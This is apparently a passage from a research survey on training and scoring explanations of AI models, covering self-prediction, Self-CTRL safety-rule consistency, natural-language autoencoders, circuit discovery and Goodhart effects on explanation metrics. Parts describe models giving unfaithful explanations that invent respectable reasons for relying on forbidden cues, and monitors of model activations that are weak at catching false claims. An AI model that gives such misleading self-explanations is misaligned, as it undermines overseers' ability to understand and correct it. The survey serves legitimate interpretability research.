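A LessWrong post also compares training models to predict their own behaviour with training them to explain it. Training to predict what the model would do under a changed input helped every model in every setting, whereas training on open-ended explanations generalised notably in only one case. The post found no sign of privileged access when comparing Qwen3-8B, trained to predict its own behaviour, with Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data to predict Qwen's. Mayne and colleagues do report an advantage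 from self-knowledge in frontier models, but it is still unclear whether training can build on it.

### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tries both options and a mixture of the two. The model produces the explanation and the behaviour separately, without seeing one while producing the other. A score then measures how well they fit together.

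They begin with a task that needs no judge. They teach Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half the coins, the training data include the probability, but for the other half they contain only sequences of flips. The model must then state the probability for a coin, and its reward is the average log-likelihood of its own flips,

$$\phi=\frac{1}{h+t}\left[h\log p+t\log(1-p)\right],$$

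for $h$ heads, $t$ tails and a stated probability $p$. With 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 earns −0.61, while 0.5 earns −0.69 and 0.9 earns −0.76. The model does best by reporting what it actually does.

Pres and colleagues applied this training to 40 of the coins without stated probabilities and kept the other 10 for testing. They also penalised changes in the flips, so that the explanations would change instead. On the test coins, the agreement between stated and actual frequencies ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had seen the true probabilities for all 90 other coins reached 0.62. The test was small, with ten coins and one random seed, but it shows that a model can improve at describing its behaviour without being told the right description.

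In the other task, the model states its safety rule for a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responds to a particular request. Eight copies of the original Llama model, with different instructions, act as jurors. They judge whether the response follows the stated rule, and the reward is their average score. Four jurors favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four reject one. They should disagree about whether the response follows the rule only if the rule is vague.

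Pres and colleagues trained on 756 requests from eight of ten categories. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. The next table also includes a test in which Gemini used each rule to write new requests that the model should refuse.

| What training changes | Normalised simulatability gain | Refusals when the rule calls for one |
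|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Explanations and behaviour | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Training the explanations made them far more useful. Gemini's accuracy was 73.2% without a rule, and the original rules lowered it to about 71%. The trained rules' gain of 0.81 implies an accuracy of about 95%.

The explanations improved mainly by becoming more permissive. In one example, a user asks the model to search applicants' personal statements for signs of poor "cultural fit", particularly among minority candidates. The original model offers to help, even though its stated rule forbids promoting discrimination. After explanation training, the model still offers to help, but its stated rule now forbids only things like instructions for suicide and recipes for explosives. The new rule describes the model's behaviour more accurately, and an auditor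 can see from it that the model will help with discriminatory requests. But the model is no safer in this case, and the rule doesn't explain why it responds as it does.

With behaviour training, the model keeps a rule against discrimination and refuses the request. The share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose to 10%. Training both explanations and behaviour brought successful attacks down to 3.5%. Explanation training alone also reduced them somewhat, despite a penalty meant to limit changes in behaviour.

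Behaviour training has a negative simulatability gain partly because it made the model easier to predict in general. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose to 78.5%, which left less room for an explanation to improve it. But the gain of −0.29 implies that the rule lowered accuracy to about 72%, so the higher starting accuracy can't be the whole reason.

The rise from 36% to 92% in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the requests depend on the rule. Explanation training produced rules against extreme content, such as instructions for starting a deadly pandemic, and Gemini then wrote requests for that content. A model with ordinary safety training would refuse these requests anyway. The 400 borderline requests avoid this problem because they are the same for every rule.

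As controls, Pres and colleagues trained two models with judges that saw only the explanation or only the response. The controls' jury scores for consistency were 0.42 and 0.61, compared with 0.84 for explanation training and 0.77 for behaviour training. Letting the judge compare the explanation with the response therefore raises the score. But on the test with Gemini's new requests, the control for behaviour training did slightly better than behaviour training itself.

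In early attempts, the model often gave "be safe" as its rule for every category, which fits almost any response and so predicts nothing. A model could also say it refuses everything and then do so. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific criteria, used a separate judge to penalise unnecessary refusals, and mixed in ordinary instruction training. The method still improved Qwen3-8B's simulatability very little, because Qwen complied with most of the training requests, so vague and precise rules earned similar scores.

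### When the judge is a language model

A judge that can guess the answer without help gives credit to explanations that add nothing. Mayne and colleagues correct for this in evaluation by subtracting a baseline, and a reward could do the same. Within one GRPO group the subtraction would change little, because every explanation of the same behaviour has the same baseline, so subtracting it leaves the advantages unchanged. It matters more when researchers compare models or choose training data. The explainer learns very little from requests whose answers the judge already predicts correctly without an explanation.

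An explanation can also reveal the answer. "I chose B because B is correct" lets a reader predict the answer perfectly without learning the reasons for it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) optimised explanations to help a second model predict the first model's answers, and penalised explanations that revealed the answer directly. Testing the reader on new inputs also makes a bare statement of the answer less useful. Subtler leaks, in which the form of an explanation signals the answer, are a case of encoding.

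Pres and colleagues first asked their jurors how likely a response was under the stated rule, but the probabilities varied too little to train on. They also struggled to stop the jurors from judging instead whether a response was good or safe by their own preferences. In the final version, they asked the jurors only whether the response complies with the rule, which gives a clearer signal but makes vague rules easier to satisfy.

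The final jury makes mistakes too. Its instructions are to answer "no" whenever the rule addresses a different topic from the request. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. The quoted part of the model's rule forbids instructions for credit-card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods, yet all eight jurors accepted the policy as compliant. The jurors run on the same small model, so they share errors that eight sets of instructions can't correct. Gemini's predictions are better evidence because Gemini provided no reward and comes from another developer.

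A judge may also reward explanations for looking appropriate. *Truthful or Fabricated?* shows that preference optimisation, which trains models towards responses that a reward model scores highly, can make explanations less faithful. The reward model scores both the answer and how appropriate the explanation is. If a model relied on a biased or forbidden cue, an explanation that admits this may score lower than one that invents a respectable reason.

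Even a sensible score can improve much more than faithfulness does. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) measures consistency, meaning how strongly an explanation supports the model's prediction, and finds that more than 62% of explanations fall short. Training on pairs of better and worse explanations improved consistency by between 43.1% and 292.3% across three families of models, but improved faithfulness by at most 9.7%. The percentages come from different scales, but the gap suggests that training mostly made explanations support the answer better, rather than report what caused it.

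Executing the explanation avoids the need for a judge. The coin task does this with a formula, and MaNtLE used a semantic parser, which turns a sentence into a rule a computer can apply. Preferences about tone or safety don't affect a parser's output, but a parser works only on sentences it can translate, which excludes most of what language models write about their own decisions.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

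Natural-language autoencoders also do without a judge's opinion. They explain an activation, which is a list of numbers inside the target model, by describing it in English. A language model called the verbaliser writes the description, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_{\mathrm{AV},\,\mathrm{AR}}\ \cos\left(\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)),\,h\right),$$

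where $h$ is the activation, $\mathrm{AV}$ the verbaliser, $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style.

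This reward doesn't depend on how convincing a description sounds, but it applies to the description as a whole. If "a text about French wine" is enough to recover most of the activation, the verbaliser can add that the author is a chemist, true or not, and lose little reward. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

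*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the same weakness using 40 conversations. The true description of an activation got a better reconstruction score than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score can therefore identify which activation a description belongs to, but it is a poor check on the individual claims.

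Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased when training rewarded recovering a single activation. Such a reward ignores useful differences between descriptions. For example, one description might fit values equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another might fit a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same expected squared error, so both receive the same reward.

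Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the range of activations that fit a description and rewards the verbaliser when the actual activation is likely given that description. On models from three families, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions help an auditor find knowledge that the model has not revealed, notice that a hint has misled the model, or catch the model inventing something. Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued.

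## Optimising explanations of a model's internal parts

A description of an activation shows what information a model holds at one point, but not which parts of the model turn that information into an answer. To find those parts, researchers treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word position separately. Each edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

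The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual model is GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by keeping it intact and ablating everything else, which means replacing the other activations with uninformative ones. This is a sufficiency test applied to the network's internal parts instead of its input. The replacements can be zeros, averages over many prompts (mean ablation), or activations from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with other names (resample ablation).

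Let $m$ be the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full network prefers "Mary" by 4, the circuit prefers "Mary" by 3, and the fully ablated network has no preference. The faithfulness is then 3/4, or 0.75. If the fully ablated network preferred "John" by 4 instead, the same circuit output would score 7/8, or 0.875.

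A circuit that preferred "Mary" by 6 would score 1.5 in the first case. It would do the task better than the network it is meant to explain, so a higher score does not always mean a more faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics, both of which average over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of $|1-f|$, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 1.5 at one size and 0.5 at another, the average of $f$ is 1, the same as if the circuits matched the network at both sizes, but the average of $|1-f|$ is 0.5.

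### Removing edges one at a time

Researchers originally found circuits by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with a greedy algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). It compares predictions using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical.

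1. Start with the whole network and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
4. If this raises the KL divergence from the full network's predictions by less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Return the remaining edges.

On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

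The threshold guarantees little about the finished circuit. Each removal adds less than $\tau$ to the divergence, but removing 31,932 edges with a threshold of 0.01 could raise it by as much as 319. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If either of two edges is enough for the task, removing the first doesn't raise the divergence, but then removing the second raises it a lot, so ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one experiment.

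ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. Removing such a component improves the logit difference ($m$ above), so a search that optimises this difference will discard the component. ACDC recovered these components in the IOI task only at very small thresholds when the objective was KL divergence.

### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace the one-by-one tests with gradient descent. Every edge from node $j$ to node $i$ gets a weight $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and node $i$ receives

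$$\sum_{j}\left[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\right],$$

where $y_j$ is the output of node $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one. The procedure, Edge Pruning, has four steps.

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
2. Run it on the original prompt, mixing the two sets of outputs according to the weights.
3. Adjust all the weights to lower the KL divergence from the full network's predictions, with a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.
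4. At the end of training, round each weight to 0 or 1.

During training, the weights are sampled using a relaxation closely related to Gumbel-Softmax. Each node receives its own mixture of the outputs of earlier nodes, so the method must store all of those outputs separately, which takes more memory than an ordinary pass.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the two methods with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge and keeps the edges with the highest estimates. The next table gives results for IOI with 30 sentence templates, on test sentences the methods had not used. Every circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges.

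| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this size, ACDC's circuits had a divergence above 0.69, which is what tossing a coin between the two names would give if the full model were certain of the right name. ACDC needed more than 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to be equally faithful. The gap was much smaller on IOI with a single template and on a task of choosing "he" or "she". Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of gradient steps.

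They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger, using 32 H100 graphics cards. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With written instructions and no worked examples, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges reached an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. But the circuit and the model gave the same answer only 90% of the time, so they differed more in behaviour than in accuracy. If every answer is either true or false, the circuit was wrong on about 6.4% of expressions that the model got right, and right on about 3.6% that the model got wrong.

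Learned masks also seem more likely to find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues reset the trained weights of networks and then tested an older method that learns a mask over nodes. The mask could still improve its score on these networks, especially with zero ablation, although it did better on the trained ones.

### Greedy and gradient methods on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares the two approaches only through related methods, because its results table includes neither ACDC nor Edge Pruning. Exact edge patching ablates one edge at a time, with all the others in place, and ranks the edges by effect. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask. EAP-IG combines EAP with integrated gradients.

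*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One entry began Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch. Another improved the choice of edges after scoring, partly by dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The next table combines CMD scores from the benchmark and the competition, and lower scores are better. Qwen-2.5 has 0.5 billion parameters, and the last column is for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

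| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Improved choice of edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average in the original benchmark, and learning a mask on top of its scores barely changes the CMD. This seems to contradict Bhaskar and colleagues, who found that learned masks did much better than plain EAP. The averaging may explain part of the difference, because CMD gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size. Circuits with less than 5% of the edges therefore make up only about 5% of the average, and zero faithfulness in all of them would worsen a method's CMD by only about 0.05. Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits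 with 3.4% of the edges, where differences between methods hardly affect CMD.

On CPR, starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG helped more, raising the score for IOI on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.37. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the model on average, so the higher score isn't clear evidence of a better explanation. In some cases, the CPR and CMD scores can't describe the same circuits. For IOI on Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, but if circuits have an average faithfulness of 3.20, their faithfulness must differ from 1 by at least 2.20 on average. The circuits probably differ because CPR favours edges with positive effects, while CMD favours edges with large effects in either direction.

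Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times. Gradient-based scores are a sensible default because they are fast and do well across the benchmark. For very small circuits, the evidence favours a learned mask, but that evidence comes mainly from Edge Pruning's developers.

### How the type of ablation changes the score

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the original IOI circuit by hand in 2023 and reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit under different combinations of conditions. Some scores were above 100% and others were below 0%.

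| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% for the most specific version |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean activations | Higher |
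| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, yet the first calculation gives it a perfect score. Miller and colleagues found large variation between individual prompts in the real circuit too.

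Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit depends partly on the ablation used. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the share of preceding characters that are x, so its algorithm is known. One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Resample ablation leaves this edge unchanged, because the positions are the same in every input, so a circuit can omit it. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the algorithms seemed to fail. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, and had every algorithm ablate edges, ACDC and the two rival algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

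Later work confirms that the choice of prompts also affects faithfulness scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. The opening names the recipient first in "ABBA" sentences ("Mary and John … John gave … to Mary") and second in "BABA" sentences. Circuits found on ABBA sentences had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA, while those found on BABA sentences scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. The test sentences affected the score more than the sentences used to find the circuit. Both sets of circuits scored higher on BABA, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding for the hand-built circuit.

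A related weakness is that a circuit can match the model on a finite set of inputs but stop matching it after a small change to one of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this by defining a circuit as robust if its output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region. This definition doesn't depend on individual test points, but it still assumes particular replacement values for the ablated components.

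A stricter form of ablation can also reveal problems that a lenient one misses. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits with mean ablation. Its early experiments used part of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. That part alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and the paper describes its circuits as by no means maximally faithful.

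Even with the ablation and circuit size fixed, the more faithful circuit isn't always better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits found by the same method. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out examples of the task. In one group of these pairs, found with a learned mask under zero ablation, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average includes only pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Beating random edges is easy by comparison. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scored better than each of 100 random edge sets of the same size.

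### Matching an algorithm to activations

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what they compute. Another approach is to propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. If the network responds to changes in these variables as the algorithm does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Suppose the proposed algorithm adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Putting this carry into the first sum changes the algorithm's answer to 32. If the network stores a carry, copying it from the second run into the first should change the network's answer to 32 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

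The carry may not correspond to individual neurons, so researchers search for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this map by gradient descent.

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates should hold the variable.
2. Run the network on both sums and rotate the two activations with the same matrix.
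3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the second activation into the first.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Adjust the matrix to make the algorithm's answer, 32, more probable.

DAS leaves the network's own weights fixed. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, it did better overall than the unsupervised alternatives. On the colour questions, it located a variable for the position of the right answer with 91 to 100% accuracy in the best layer of each of three models. For the carry, its best accuracy was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues consider the results no better than chance. These models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

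### Maps that fit untrained networks

A more flexible map could find such a form, but could also find variables that the network doesn't have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is a map that aligns them.

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
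- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that can lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. The activation for 17 + 25 identifies the sum, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the carry and write it into a coordinate, even if the network never does. After the swap, the coordinates represent "17 + 25 with a carry of 0", and the reverse map can return any activation that makes the network answer 32.

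The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm for IOI had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With randomly initialised models of every size tested, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, even though these models had learned nothing and did not meet the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. Testing on new examples of the same kind therefore did not expose the problem.

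Flexible maps also obscure which layer a variable is in. One small network was trained to take two pairs of inputs and judge whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Rotations fitted the proposed algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, while flexible maps fitted it almost perfectly in all three.

Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about an entry in their competition that added non-linear functions to DAS. The entry increased the average accuracy for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. They ask for further checks that the variable belongs to the model, since the added functions might have learned it independently. A simpler non-linear version also reached 70% on this task but scored 53% on the carry, slightly below DAS.

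### Restricting the map

Limiting the map to rotations makes success informative again, because a rotation can't calculate a missing variable. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotations approached perfect accuracy only late in training, after the model had learned the task, whereas an 8-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

This restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, as directions or flat subspaces of an activation. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma, because rotations may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but never agreed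 on a solution.

Defenders of causal abstraction reply that its definition always required a further choice, that of the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this choice to the broader question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. On this view, the theorem gives researchers reason to justify the operations they allow, not to give up the approach. The paper also notes that, as of August 2025, there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. That supports rotations as a working assumption. But it is weak evidence that non-linear variables are rare, because the flexible maps that could find them would also appear to find them where none exist.

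Agreement under swaps also does not determine where a variable is stored. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) therefore distinguishes exact agreement from a constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable a separate block of the network's coordinates.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, because some of them connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful variables on tasks that needed more flexibility, but adding a general linear map, which can also stretch activations, made these false, or "parasitic", pathways more likely. *Parasite Features* still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether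 the pathways they find are parasitic.

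## How optimised explanations game the metric

Flexible alignment maps reached perfect scores on networks that had learned nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A metric that is reasonable for comparing existing explanations can therefore become unreliable once an algorithm searches for the highest-scoring one.

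### Why a harder search finds bigger errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the law using a simple model,

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. For an explanation, $M$ is its score on a metric and $G$ is its faithfulness. Both high faithfulness and a large error produce a high score, so a search for the highest score favours both.

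Suppose all the candidate explanations are equally faithful, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. On average, the best of 10 candidates will score 0.15 above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will score 0.32 above it. Both gains come entirely from error, although the larger search appears to achieve twice as much.

Candidates usually differ in faithfulness too, so part of the gain is real. How much depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and a search keeps only explanations that score at least $m$. A perfectly faithful explanation passes if its error is at least $m-1$, but a worthless one needs an error of at least $m$. The perfect explanation is more likely to pass by a factor of

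$$R(m)=\frac{P(\xi\ge m-1)}{P(\xi\ge m)}.$$

| Distribution of errors | $R$ as the threshold rises | Average faithfulness of the selected explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Stays constant | Levels off |
| Power law | Falls towards 1 | Rises, then falls back |

If the errors are exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1, and faithfulness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average faithfulness of the selected explanations levels off at about 0.9 as scores rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimisation neither improves faithfulness nor reduces it.

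Under a power law, very large errors are much more common. If the probability of an error above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$, a perfect explanation is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a worthless one at a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at a threshold of 10. At high thresholds, nearly every explanation that passes does so because of its error. This is the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does harm.

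Even then, the selected explanations are no worse on average than a random candidate, as long as the errors are independent of faithfulness. They can be much worse if the least faithful explanations have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the score rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. Explanation metrics could have a milder version of this problem, because some explanations score well by exploiting a flaw in the metric while revealing very little about the model.

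El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share of the candidates than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe share is about the top half, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A random search that returns the best of 1,000 sets of words selects the top 0.1%, which would require 0.9999995. These figures illustrate the risk but do not estimate it for explanation metrics, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang did not study and whose errors may have thinner tails.

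They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across random settings, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. But out of 100,000 settings, the one that scored best on the measure had a goal value of only 986, while the best available was 56,539.

### Masks that exploit unfamiliar inputs

An optimiser that changes only the explanation can still exploit the fixed target model's behaviour on unusual inputs. Gradient methods are especially good at this because they can adjust every pixel at once.

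Suppose an object in a photograph raises the model's raw score for the right class by 3. Of the 50,000 background pixels, half raise the score by 0.0002 each and half lower it by the same amount, so together they have no effect. Blurring the object lowers the score by 3. Blurring only the 25,000 background pixels that raise the score lowers it by 5, because the pixels that cancelled them out remain.

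An optimiser with no limit on the mask's size or roughness would blur both the object and these background pixels. Most of the highlighted pixels would then be specks of background. Such a mask is called adversarial, by analogy with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a classifier to fail. The score does drop, but the drop depends on a one-sided pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs, and the background as a whole made no difference to the score in the original image.

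Adversarial masks tend to look like scattered dots and are fragile. If neighbouring pixels have unrelated effects, a mask shifted by one pixel covers roughly equal numbers of background pixels that lower the score and that raise it. The extra drop of 5 then disappears, while the drop from blurring the object barely changes. This is why Fong and Vedaldi shifted the image at random and used a coarse mask.

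*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) suggests that ordinary attributions can benefit from similar artefacts. It introduces MeTFA, which smooths an attribution by taking roughly the median over many noisy versions of the input. Smoothing slightly lowered the scores of some explainers on standard faithfulness metrics, but significantly raised them on metrics that also test robustness. The paper's explanation is that the unsmoothed attributions may have overfitted to artefacts or fragile features. This is plausible, but smoothing can also remove real detail, and an explainer designed to resist noise should do well on a metric that adds noise.

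With text, a search can produce an off-distribution input by hiding most of the words, so it doesn't need thousands of tiny effects. Researchers disagree about why this is a problem. The usual argument, which Hooker and colleagues made for image models, is that a drop in accuracy could come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model. They argue that replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change, and that training on the altered text would have produced a different model.

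Their own objection is that scores on such inputs depend heavily on the model's initial weights and training settings, as in their example of the classifier that never saw the mask token. They call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose two copies of that classifier, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token alone 0.30 and the second gives it 0.70. Masking "superb" then lowers the probability by 0.60 in the first copy and 0.20 in the second, even if the copies agree on every real word.

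The initial weights helped to form the model, so an explanation that reflects them is faithful to its behaviour on masked text. But most users want to know how the model behaves on ordinary text. Searching makes the problem worse, because the algorithm compares hundreds of masked texts and returns the one with the most favourable output, even if that output is mainly the result of a random seed. One sign of the problem is that scores vary between copies of a model that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs. Training on masked inputs reduces the problem.

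### Explanations that encode the answer

Some systems train two networks together, a selector that chooses which features to show and a predictor that answers using only those features. The two can develop a code. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector shows a full stop whenever the answer is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can then recover the answer perfectly, even though the punctuation mark is no evidence for it.

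Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, analyse this problem, which they call encoding. The networks they study maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\mathrm{pred}}(y\mid x_S)-\lambda\,|S|\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of features the selector chooses for the input $x$, $x_S$ contains their values, and $q_{\mathrm{pred}}(y\mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$. The second term penalises large selections. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

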